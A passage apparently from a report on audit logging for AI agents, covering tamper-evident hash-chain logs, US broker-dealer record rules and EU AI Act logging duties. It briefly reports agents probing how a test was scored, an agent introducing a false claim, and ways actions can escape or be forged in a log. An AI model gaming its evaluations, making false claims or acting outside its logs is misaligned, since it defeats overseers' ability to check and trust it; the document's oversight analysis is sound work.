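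The first three rows mostly confirm that the code works, since any edit changes a hash. The simulated forger evidently left the later hashes alone, or the chain would have detected no edits. The last row is the most relevant to a dispute with the operator, because an operator that can edit its log can also recompute the later hashes, which creates a fork. Without anchoring, the system detected no forks.

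The full system adds only about 27 microseconds per event, with a median total of 48 against 20 for an ordinary log. The paper's summary mistakenly gives the 48 as the added time. It also gives 512 bytes as the increase in the size of an entry, but that is the total size, and the increase is 240 bytes. About one event in a hundred takes some 30 milliseconds because it closes a batch and the recorder has to sign the anchor. The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent. Recording these added about 14 microseconds per event, but the runs included no approvals or delegations, so most of the evidence comes from invented workloads.

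Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of it. The researchers measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices, so the real cost could differ a lot.

Anyone who controls the machine can rewrite entries undetected until the recorder anchors them. Smaller batches shorten that time but cost more. At one event per second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill. A small shop that logged 30 events a day would need more than three days, so it should anchor every hour instead, which would cost less than six cents a day at the paper's price.

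The eight fields also helped with searches. In a simulated incident, the researchers looked for the rule that had checked a harmful action. A text search of the ordinary log returned 79 results, only one of them correct, while a search of the policy field returned only that one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the questions, and a good existing audit system would probably have done better than their text search. The benefit comes from the fields, not the cryptography, so a company could have it without a blockchain.

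### Actions missing from the log

The Flight Recorder can't show that every action reached the log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude this from their goals. If the shop's agent used a browser to email a customer from a free account, and the recorder covered only the shop's own email tool, the message would leave no entry. Every hash and root would still match. The same would happen if the shop switched the recorder off for ten minutes. Although a missing batch leaves a visible break, the log contains no sign of an event the recorder never received.

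The system can't detect false entries either. Someone who takes over the machine can send the recorder false events, which it will hash and anchor like any others. Only entries from before the takeover remain trustworthy. A tamper-evident log of the OpenAI agents' runs could therefore have preserved the false entries along with the true ones.

Zorz describes an outside witness that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. This catches an operator who deletes entries later, but it can't reveal actions that the recorder never logged. The Flight Recorder's designers have suggested, but not built, a setup in which the program that passes on tool calls runs inside secure hardware. The hardware can certify to outsiders that the program is the published version. This would make it much harder to bypass the recorder unnoticed, though an agent with another route to the internet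 could still do it.

Comparing the log with somebody else's records is a more practical check. If the card company's monthly statement lists 312 refunds and the shop's log lists 311, the log is missing one, and the statement shows which. METR did a similar check on OpenAI's data by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board, an estimate that no hash could have produced. The method works only for actions that leave a record somewhere else, so it would miss a chat reply that neither side had saved.

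### Write-once storage, timestamps and the IETF draft

A company can protect its log in simpler ways. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared several in theory but did not test them against their own system.

| Method | What it adds | Whom outsiders must trust | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Nobody can change or delete an entry before a set date | The storage provider | The operator chooses what to store |
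| Timestamping service | A signed statement that a hash existed at a certain time | The service | The operator can have two versions stamped |
| Transparency log | A public list of hashes that can only grow | The list's operator | Both sides must accept the list |
| Public blockchain | A list that no single company runs | The network's continued operation | Higher cost, and late anchors may go unnoticed |

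Write-once storage prevents changes to a log, while hashes only reveal them. The researchers consider write-once storage and a hash chain together sufficient for a company's internal audits. They recommend a blockchain only when the parties to a dispute have no third party they both trust. If there is one, they say, a timestamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. Most disputes over an agent's messages or payments probably do involve a trusted third party, because a card company, a bank or an email provider already holds part of the evidence.

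Sharif's IETF draft, *Agent Audit Trail*, also uses a hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues criticised the draft's first version for lacking Merkle trees, anchoring and selective disclosure. The August 2026 revision still has no Merkle trees, but it adds optional timestamps from an outside service. It also recommends keeping a second copy of the log in append-only storage run by someone other than the agent's operator, and comparing the two copies regularly.

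The revision sets stricter rules than the Flight Recorder for when to write log entries. For systems the EU classes as high-risk, it requires one entry before any payment, message or database change and expects another afterwards. The two entries serve the same purpose as the intent and outcome records for a database write. The Flight Recorder stores the proposal and the result in a single event, so a crash just after a payment could leave no entry.

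The draft has two weaknesses that the Flight Recorder largely avoids. First, each session has its own chain, which starts from nothing, so if the shop deleted all of session 5521, no other session's chain would break. The Flight Recorder's epoch roots run across sessions, so such a deletion would show. Second, the draft lets an operator delete an entry for privacy by replacing it with a "tombstone" that keeps the old hash, and has the checking software accept the resulting break. An operator could remove an inconvenient entry and cite privacy, and an auditor would see that something was gone but not what it was.

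Sharif also recommends that a program independent of the agent write the log, because such a program has no incentive to leave anything out. But the shop may run that program, and the shop does have one. Another proposal, IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), has the same limit. It gives the signing key to the platform that operates the log so that an agent can't forge its own log, but this does little to protect a customer if the shop owns the platform.

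For 40-dollar refunds, a hash chain in write-once storage and a daily timestamp would be enough. At almost no cost, the shop could also print the latest hash at the bottom of each confirmation email. Each customer would then have a hash that could reveal later changes to any entry up to that point.

### Recording the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The Flight Recorder deliberately omits this text and keeps only the action the model proposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the reasoning varies in form between providers and versions and may expose private data or trade secrets, and that a provider's contract may prohibit storing it. In contrast, the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log how an agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

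The Flight Recorder captures a little of this indirectly. The context field lists what the agent had read, though not which parts affected its decision. The policy field shows plans that a rule blocked, but the log has no entry for plans the model dropped by itself.

The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for keeping the reasoning. In the account Schneier quotes, Hugging Face worked mainly from records of what the agents did and concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mostly wanted to find out how the test was scored. A company needs to know which motive was the real one to prevent a repeat. The incident also supports the worry about trade secrets, since OpenAI let METR publish only thirty excerpts of the reasoning word for word.

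An agent's reasoning is still self-report. It can help explain why the agent acted, but the customer-service tests showed that it is poor evidence of what the agent did.

As a compromise, Sharif's draft proposes an optional hash of the reasoning in the log, though somebody still has to keep the text. If the provider makes the reasoning available, the best arrangement is to put its hash in the chain and store the text separately, with tighter access and a shorter retention period than the rest of the record. For a routine refund, the shop could delete the text after a few weeks, because a customer who disputes the payment mainly needs to know whether the money moved. After a serious incident, the company should suspend that deletion at once, since investigators may have no other evidence of why the agent acted.

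## Broker-dealer rules in the United States: keeping what AI sends to clients

A US broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, has much less choice than the shop in the refund example about how long to keep its agent's messages. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, requires broker-dealers to keep their business messages for at least three years. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it covers everything the firm sends, whether a person or a program wrote it. The SEC has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on securities firms that failed to keep messages.

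### What a firm must keep

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires a broker-dealer to keep the originals of all communications it receives and copies of all those it sends, including messages between its own staff, for three years. They must be easily accessible for the first two. The main limit is that the communications must relate to the firm's "business as such", a phrase that firms and regulators have argued about for years. The text of the rule is in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, under the title *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*.

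The firm must also keep any approval of a message, such as a supervisor's approval of an agent's email. The duty covers all communications, so a firm that keeps only a sample of its traces can't rely on them to comply. The rule does not require proof that a message arrived. A bounce notice is arguably a communication the firm has received, so the firm may have to keep it, but it doesn't have to match the notice to the original email.

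### Unalterable storage or a full audit trail

Until the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. They can now use either that format or a system that logs every modification and deletion with its date and time and allows the firm to recreate the original. A hash chain alone doesn't qualify because it can't recreate the original.

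Suppose an employee corrects a stored message that says a refund is 45 dollars when it should say 40. In unalterable storage, the correction is saved as a new record and the old one stays. With an audit trail, the employee can edit the record itself, but the firm must still be able to produce the 45-dollar version.

The audit trail must also identify "the individual" who made a change, "if applicable". When an agent makes the change, the firm should log the agent and the run, even though it could argue that the requirement doesn't apply because an agent isn't an individual. Otherwise, the change would be as hard to attribute as one made through a shared login.

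Whichever option a firm chooses, its system must automatically check that it is storing records completely and accurately, and the firm needs a backup or some other way to reach the records if the system fails. The firm must also be able to give regulators copies immediately, both in a form people can read and in one software can use. The rule relies on regulators' power to inspect the records and punish the firm. Unlike the Agent Flight Recorder, it does not require the firm to give hashes to an outsider.

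### Penalties for messages in the wrong app

The duty to keep a message does not depend on the app that carried it. But a firm can keep only the messages its systems capture, and when an employee texts a client from a personal phone, the firm usually has no copy. Regulators call these messages off-channel communications. They can break the recordkeeping rules even when the same words would have been legal if sent through the firm's email system.

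The SEC charged more than 100 firms over such messages and imposed $2.2 billion in penalties, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the industry's main trade body, gives the same total but counts over 90 cases, ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported. The counts may differ because one case can involve several firms. Twenty-six firms agreed in 2024 to pay a total of nearly $393 million, about $15 million each on average, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. Several paid less because they had reported themselves.

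Firms also lose messages on channels they have approved. InvestmentNews reports that Ally Invest, an online broker, failed to preserve more than 22 million electronic communications because of technical errors, and could not fully answer dozens of inquiries from regulators. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, which supervises broker-dealers under the SEC's oversight, fined the firm $850,000.

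If a developer connects an agent to a messaging service that the firm's archive doesn't cover, the firm has the same problem as when employees message clients from personal phones. The agent could send thousands of unrecorded messages before anyone noticed. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* recommends blocking channels and features that prevent a firm from keeping records. This is easier with an agent than with an employee, because the developer can leave the messaging tool out of the harness. If the agent has a browser, the firm must also stop it from opening a webmail account.

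FINRA (2025) also suggests watching for a sudden drop in activity on an approved channel, which may mean that people have moved to another channel. The same check could work for agents if the firm knows how many messages to expect.

### A change in enforcement policy

Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in 2025, has criticised these cases. In October 2025, ThinkAdvisor (2025) quoted him saying some recordkeeping cases had consumed resources "not commensurate with any measure of investor harm". In March 2026, he complained that Rule 17a-4 had become a "dragnet" in off-channel cases (ThinkAdvisor (2026)).

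The SEC then planned two proposals on recordkeeping for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). The SEC labels both "deregulatory", and Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* takes this as a sign that the SEC intends to narrow the recordkeeping duty. Neither proposal appears to have come out by early December.

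Atkins criticized the penalties, but Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that they made firms work harder at keeping records. For now, a firm that deploys an agent should assume that the existing duty applies in full. If it stops archiving some messages because it expects a looser rule, and the SEC doesn't adopt one, it can't capture those messages later.

### When a chatbot's message is the firm's

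In May 2024, FINRA wrote in its guidance on advertising that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or AI generates them, and that this responsibility includes meeting the SEC's and FINRA's recordkeeping requirements. A broker-dealer therefore could not use Air Canada's argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own statements.

Under FINRA's guidance, a firm can use a link to add detail to a fair message, but not to correct one that is false or misleading on its face. So FINRA also rejects a version of the airline's other argument, that the chatbot's reply linked to the correct rule.

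How a firm must supervise a chatbot depends on who receives its messages. FINRA's Rule 2210 divides written communications into three categories:

- Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days. The firm needs written procedures for reviewing it but doesn't have to check every message before sending it.
- A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A principal, a supervisor with the right qualifications, must normally approve it first. The exceptions include messages in an interactive online forum and those that neither recommend nor promote anything.
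- An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, and the firm can set its own review procedures.

These categories fit AI poorly. If an agent sends 30 customers the same sentence in a month, the firm has probably made one retail communication. If the agent rewords the sentence for each customer, the firm could argue that it has sent 30 pieces of correspondence, even though the customers all received the same information. When the firm sends the first message, it may not know how many will follow.

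FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) acknowledges that prior approval is hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because of their speed and volume. It proposes letting each firm decide which retail communications need approval before use, based on factors such as the product's complexity and whether the message makes a recommendation. For AI, a firm could also consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool. Firms would remain fully responsible for what they send and would have to keep evidence that they followed their own procedures.

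The proposal is sensible for routine messages, since a principal who had to approve hundreds of chatbot replies a day would probably check them no better than the physicians in the simulation checked their drafts. But with fewer checks beforehand, the firm depends more on its records to find errors afterwards. Comments closed on 11 September. As of 1 December, FINRA's *Notices* listed neither a final version nor a notice specifically about keeping AI records. FINRA did adopt a separate change to Rule 2210 that will allow some projections of investment performance from February 2027.

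### Prompt logs, model versions and agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, covers AI agents for the first time, according to *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. The report's AI chapter, *GenAI*, warns that agents may act beyond their users' intended authority and that multi-step reasoning can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain". It suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which may include storing logs of both and tracking which model version they used and when. It adds that firms exploring agents might consider how to track the agents' actions and decisions, and where a person should oversee them.

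FINRA states in the report's introduction that the report creates no new legal requirements and that firms should not infer any from the practices it describes. The table separates firms' existing legal duties from FINRA's suggestions.

| Record or control | Status |
|---|---|
| Messages to and from clients | Binding under SEC Rule 17a-4 |
| Any approval of a message | Binding under SEC Rule 17a-4 |
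| Fair and accurate content in messages to the public | Binding under FINRA Rule 2210 |
| Written procedures for supervising messages | Binding under FINRA Rule 3110 |
| Logs of prompts and outputs | Suggested, unless the text is itself a record the firm must keep |
| Model version and dates of use | Suggested |
| Tracking of an agent's actions and decisions | Suggested, though resulting trades and payments need their own records |

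The duty to keep communications may cover only part of a prompt. When a client types a question to a chatbot, the firm has received a communication and must keep it. The harness may add hidden instructions and a page from the client's file before passing the question to the model. FINRA suggests keeping the whole prompt, but the duty doesn't clearly cover these additions. Similarly, the firm must keep the reply it sent, but may have no duty to keep an earlier draft that a filter changed.

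Only suggesting that firms record the model version is a weakness, because a firm that finds one bad answer needs to know which other clients received answers from the same version. Rule 17a-4 already covers software changes for one type of record, reports that screen customer accounts for unusual activity. Firms must keep these reports for 18 months or be able to regenerate them. If a software change makes it impossible to regenerate a report, the firm must be able to give regulators the settings that produced it. Settings alone would not be enough for a language model, which can answer the same question differently each time, so the firm needs to keep both the text of the answer and the model version.

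### One sentence through three channels

Suppose the refund agent works for a broker-dealer instead of a shop, and the firm has charged a client twice for the same commission. The agent emails the client, "We have refunded the $40 commission that we charged you twice." It repeats the sentence in the firm's app, where the client has asked about the charge, and sends it to a supervisor as an internal note. The table also covers the refund's entry in the client's account and a phone call in which the agent reads the sentence in a synthetic voice.

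| Form | Must the firm keep it? | Rule | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the client | Yes, as correspondence | 17a-4(b)(4) | Three years, the first two easily accessible |
| Reply in the app's chat | Yes, along with the client's question | 17a-4(b)(4) | The same |
| Note to the supervisor | Yes, as an internal communication about the firm's business | 17a-4(b)(4) | The same |
| Refund entry in the client's account | Yes, as a financial record | 17a-4(a) | Six years, the first two easily accessible |
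| Phone call | Usually not | No general duty to record calls | None |

The email, the chat reply and the note have the same retention period, but FINRA's standards for communications with the public apply only to the email and the chat reply. A false note could still mislead the supervisor and cause other violations. FINRA Rule 3110.09 also covers the retention of correspondence and internal communications.

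If the agent sent the chat reply through an app that the firm doesn't archive, the firm would still have to keep the reply but would be unable to. But Rule 17a-4 mentions recordings of phone calls only where another law already requires them, for certain derivatives. A client who heard the same promise by phone therefore couldn't count on the firm having a copy, unlike a client who read it.

The note would also be harder to classify if the agent had written it to a private memory file, because nobody else would have received it and it may not be a communication. If another agent later read the file and acted on it, the firm would have a better reason to treat the note as a communication.

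### Volume and uncertain scope

In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, sent to the SEC on 15 October 2025, SIFMA asked for changes to the retention rules. It argued that the SEC's broad reading of "communications" had created "unmanageable compliance burdens" without a matching benefit to investors. It wants firms to be required to keep only messages to and from clients that are substantively about investment advice or transactions. According to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*, it also objects that the SEC punishes firms for lost records even when they have tried in good faith to comply. SIFMA also objects to the undertaking that outside companies must sign to store firms' records. It says many providers refuse to sign, which has kept firms from using more secure cloud services.

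The SEC has given two different replies to the industry's criticism. Its *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), filed to renew its approval to collect these records, describes them as mostly standard records that any prudent person in the business would keep. That is convincing for the filing's examples, such as income, trading and account balances, but less so for every internal message. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025) reports an SEC estimate that about 3,298 firms spend an average of 254 hours a year on the rule. That is about five hours a week, but an average is a poor guide to the burden on a large firm. Atkins, by contrast, largely agrees with the criticism.

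FINRA accepts that message volume is a reason not to require approvals, but it still holds firms responsible for the messages. In a comment on FINRA's July proposal, the compliance practitioner Arroyave supports the risk-based approach but argues that FINRA underestimates the approach's cost. Arroyave adds that a firm can't review a message it never captured, so capturing messages should come before any discussion of reviewing them with AI.

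The volume of agent messages is a better reason not to review them all than not to keep them all. Text takes up little space, and the harness already handles each message, so saving a copy is much easier than recovering texts from employees' phones. Uncertainty about which messages the rules cover is a more serious problem. A group of agents may exchange hundreds of messages to prepare one email, and the SEC has not made clear which of those count as internal communications.

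SIFMA's proposal would settle that by exempting all internal messages, including the note to the supervisor. This would remove useful evidence. The AI Village's false claim about Heifer International, for example, began in a message between agents. A firm that kept only the emails would know what its clients had read, but not which agent had introduced the error. The SEC could instead require firms to keep, of their internal messages, only those that an employee received or that an agent used in writing to a client.

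## The EU AI Act's logging duty and the standards behind it

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires logs only from AI systems that it classes as high-risk, whereas the SEC's rule covers a firm's messages whatever software wrote them. The Act lets the companies that build high-risk systems decide most of what the logs contain. EU legislators have postponed the logging duty until December 2027 at the earliest, partly because the technical standards that should fill in the details are late.

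### A refund agent and a credit agent

The Act classifies an agent as high-risk based on what people use it for, not how it works. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, forms a second high-risk group.

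The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because handling a complaint about a double charge is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent that decides whether someone may borrow 5,000 euros is almost certainly high-risk. The Act exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision, but Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that this exemption is hard to argue for when an agent calls tools and acts on the results by itself.

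The same software could be high-risk in one use and not in another. If the shop let its refund agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, based on how likely they are to repay, the agent would be assessing credit. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, explains that a company takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The shop would then be responsible for the agent's logging capabilities, even if it had bought the agent from another company.

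### Articles 12, 19 and 26

The logging duty is in Article 12, which the European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces in full. A high-risk system must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime, so notes that employees type up afterwards are not enough. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may lead to a "substantial modification"
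- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

The only detailed list of fields applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and not to credit agents. The biometric systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

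Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*). Providers that are financial institutions keep them with their other regulatory documents. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers (appliedAI Institute, *Record keeping*). A log kept for six months would still have existed when Moffatt complained to Air Canada, but not when the tribunal ruled. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so, as Mahale observes, the general description of a system can be kept twenty times as long as the record of any one decision.

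Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. A lender might hold the chat with the applicant, while the provider holds the calls to the model. The email service that delivers the refusal is normally neither provider nor deployer, so the Act does not oblige it to keep the delivery record. To be sure of having the mail server's reply, the lender has to copy it into its own log.

Article 13 requires the provider to document how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. ChatGPT's conversation logs had no complete guide of this kind. Penalties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though Help Net Security expects smaller companies to pay less.

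### The postponement

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the regulation's preamble, the reasons for the delay were late standards and the slow creation of national bodies to supervise and assess AI systems.

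Under Article 86, a person who believes that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed them can demand an explanation from the deployer. Mahale points out that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, but because of the postponement, nobody has to keep the logs that could support an explanation until sixteen months later. A rejected borrower could therefore demand an explanation from a lender that has kept no logs. Providers also already have to investigate the causes of serious incidents, even though the logging duty does not yet apply.

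The borrower may not be able to use Article 86 yet. According to Mahale, the postponement also covers the part of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 applies to no systems until the postponement ends. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) mentions a postponement only for the two parts that contain the requirements and the companies' obligations. It is unclear whether the lender's argument would succeed, but a lender that starts logging now will not have to rely on it.

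A log may not settle what caused a refusal anyway. Mahale simulated a chain of four steps in which one step retrieved information and a later one acted on it, then compared methods of assigning responsibility. A method that looks for the step where the outcome became inevitable picked the later step in all 60 runs, while one that looks for the step that made the difference picked the retrieval in 52 of them. Both results are defensible, so an explanation of a refusal would have to state which meaning of "cause" it uses.

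### Output text, recipient and channel

Article 12 does not mention the text of an output, its recipient or its delivery channel. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated compliance checks, goes further than the article by faulting logs that lack any of six "mandatory fields", including the output and the operator's identity. These fields are sensible to record, but the article requires none of them for a credit agent.

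Some of them do follow from the three purposes. The table applies those purposes to a credit agent that refuses a loan by email.

| Part of the record | In Article 12's text? | What the purposes imply |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | No | Needed, because otherwise nobody could see that the agent refused one group far more often than another |
| Exact text of the email | No | Probably needed, because a false statement about how to appeal could cost the applicant a remedy |
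| Recipient | No | Arguably needed, because sending one applicant's finances to another would violate privacy, a fundamental right |
| Channel and receipt | No | Hard to derive, unless the provider has identified failed delivery as a risk |
| System version | No | Needed to tell when a substantial modification took place |
| Person who checked the result | Only for remote biometric identification | Useful for the deployer's monitoring, but not clearly required |

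A provider could dispute several of these rows. Mahale reads all three purposes as being about the system as a whole, so a provider could satisfy them and still be unable to reconstruct one contested decision. Authorities will be able to demand the logs from December 2027, but the provider largely decides how detailed they are. This seriously weakens the Act as a way to find out what an agent told a particular person.

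Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and it may be a better basis for demanding detailed logs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty and still be useless for showing that oversight was possible. For example, a log might record every refusal but not whether an employee could have stopped it.

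Voluntary guidance is more specific than the Act. *Agentic process evidence* reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, wants audit logs of security-critical actions that an AI takes on its own initiative to include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. A lender can also test its log in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes picking one case and asking what the system received and produced, who reviewed it, what changed afterwards, and which system was in force. A lender whose agent emails applicants should also ask whether the message arrived.

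### Tamper-proof logs

Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 of the Act expressly requires tamper-proof logs, although it is often claimed that the Act does. Sharif's IETF draft sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, which the Act does not require.

Help Net Security's article acknowledges that Article 12 does not use the term, but argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. Its author is developing a tool that signs agents' actions. The argument is too strong, since Moffatt's screenshot and Hugging Face's logs were both useful evidence although someone could have edited them.

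The Act doesn't require write-once storage or a hash chain, but a lender still has good reason to use both, because a regulator is more likely to trust a log that nobody could have changed unnoticed.

### What the standards add

Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show themselves that they meet the requirements.

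Two documents are meant to do this for logging. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, comes from the two main international standards organisations, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act.

Neither document gives a company the presumption yet. The international standard reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026. The German standards body DIN now lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but still marks the European version as a final draft. The other document, the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European standards organisation CEN, went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date on its project page. Comments closed on 20 August, and CEN plans to publish the framework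 on 30 May 2027. The Commission's request for these standards expires three months earlier, on 28 February 2027, so it may need an extension.

The request gives the drafters little direction. Mahale found that its logging specification is 32 words long and requires them to cover all the elements of Article 12. The law leaves the details to the standard, but the request for the standard refers back to the law. The drafters will therefore decide what, if anything, the standards say about recipients or messages.

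The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 comes much closer to describing a delivery log than Article 12 does. Under the draft, logs can include generated content and decisions such as approving a transaction, but they don't have to. The events that trigger an entry include a user's request, the outcome of that request and the transmission of user information, though the choice of which events to log depends on risk. The draft also defines a "transfer of control", in which one controller hands a system over to another.

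Providers would have to explain and justify their choice of what to log in their technical documentation, along with the precision of their timestamps and what happens when the log runs out of space. An auditor could then at least challenge a decision to leave out emails.

The draft's section on what each entry should contain seems to be mostly about failures. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identifiers. A credit agent that followed this list would record a timed-out database write in detail, but it might record very little about a refusal it sent to the wrong applicant if no error was reported.

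CEN's draft defines an event more broadly than most logging systems do, because it includes an expected change that does not happen. A refund that never reached the database would count, as would an acknowledgement that never arrived. An ordinary log records what occurred, so to log these missing events, software would have to know what to expect and detect its absence. The draft's examples are mostly about sensor readings, processor use, accuracy and security status, which suggests that its drafters were thinking more about machines than correspondence.

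Two other definitions in the draft limit how much it can help an individual. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of what happened for an authority or the provider to verify that the system worked as approved, without mentioning the person who received the decision. It defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts damage to property only if it can lead to one of those. A discriminatory refusal of credit would qualify as harm, but an accidental second refund of 40 dollars would not.

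The provider must also consider whether the harm in any hazardous situation it has identified is irreversible. For example, a family that lost a house because of a lender's wrongful refusal can't get it back when the lender corrects its records. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until people can identify and attribute it. That could take much longer than the six-month minimum, since a pattern of discrimination may take years to emerge.

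### The interaction-trace gap

Even a log of every output can miss what happened between an agent and the people working with it. For this reason, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work. The paper attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation, uncorrected misunderstandings, and oversight that nobody exercised.

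The paper proposes a minimum record with six parts. The table applies them to an invented loan application that an agent assesses and an employee named Lind decides.

| Part | What it records | Entry for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Authority transitions | Handovers between the AI and a person | Agent to Lind at 10:02; Lind to agent at 10:06, to send the refusal |
| Declared and observed role | What the AI is supposed to do, and what it does in practice | Declared: advises. Observed: staff followed its last 212 recommendations |
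| Oversight checkpoints | Where a person was supposed to check, and what they did | Lind opened the summary but not the payslips |
| Repair episodes | Misunderstandings and corrections | The applicant had given monthly income as annual; the agent recalculated |
| Grounding signals | Signs that the person and the AI understood each other | Lind confirmed that the corrected income was the one used |
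| Final decision ownership | Who is responsible for the decision | Lind |

The second row shows why the idea is useful. Each of the 212 decisions could look properly approved in an ordinary log, and only the pattern across them suggests that the agent, officially an adviser, was making the decisions. The first row would also show who held the case at any moment, which matters if the agent sends a refusal before Lind has finished.

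The legal claim is weaker than the practical one. Article 12 requires the names of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, so it is hard to argue that every other system needs a fuller record of its reviewers. Article 14 covers oversight, and the European drafters have given it a separate document, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also known as prEN 18229-3, which was open for comment until 7 October. The paper's proposal would fit better in that document.

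The paper illustrates its record with an invented hiring process and Moffatt's dispute. The hiring process is the better example because recruitment is a high-risk use and usually involves several handovers. In Moffatt's case, a fuller record might have connected the chat to the refund request that employees handled afterwards, but an ordinary output log could have preserved the reply and the link that the case depended on.

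One objection is that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, as the drafters of ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledge. But basic logging need not take much work to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing AI applications, in about 32 person-hours over two working days. The traces partly covered Article 12 and also helped the developers diagnose errors that customers reported. But they identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who oversaw the AI. Recording individuals would have meant changing both how people log in and how the system keeps its logs, and several parts of the ICML paper's record depend on identifying individuals. A person or some software would also have to decide what counts as a misunderstanding.

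The company's researchers also expected identifying individuals to conflict with privacy, which is the more serious objection. The paper's record would let a manager monitor Lind as closely as a log of draft reviews lets a hospital monitor its clinicians. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions and private records to developers and auditors who don't need to see them. It recommends limiting the logs' purposes, access and retention period, and extracting only what a dispute requires. The AI Act does not override data-protection law, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so a lender can't use Article 12 to justify unlimited monitoring of its staff.

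Of the six parts, handovers and the final decision-maker are easy to record and reveal little about how someone works, so a lender should log them for every application. It can calculate how often a team as a whole follows the agent's advice, without ranking individuals. Details of what an employee opened need the same access restrictions as the clinicians' timing data.
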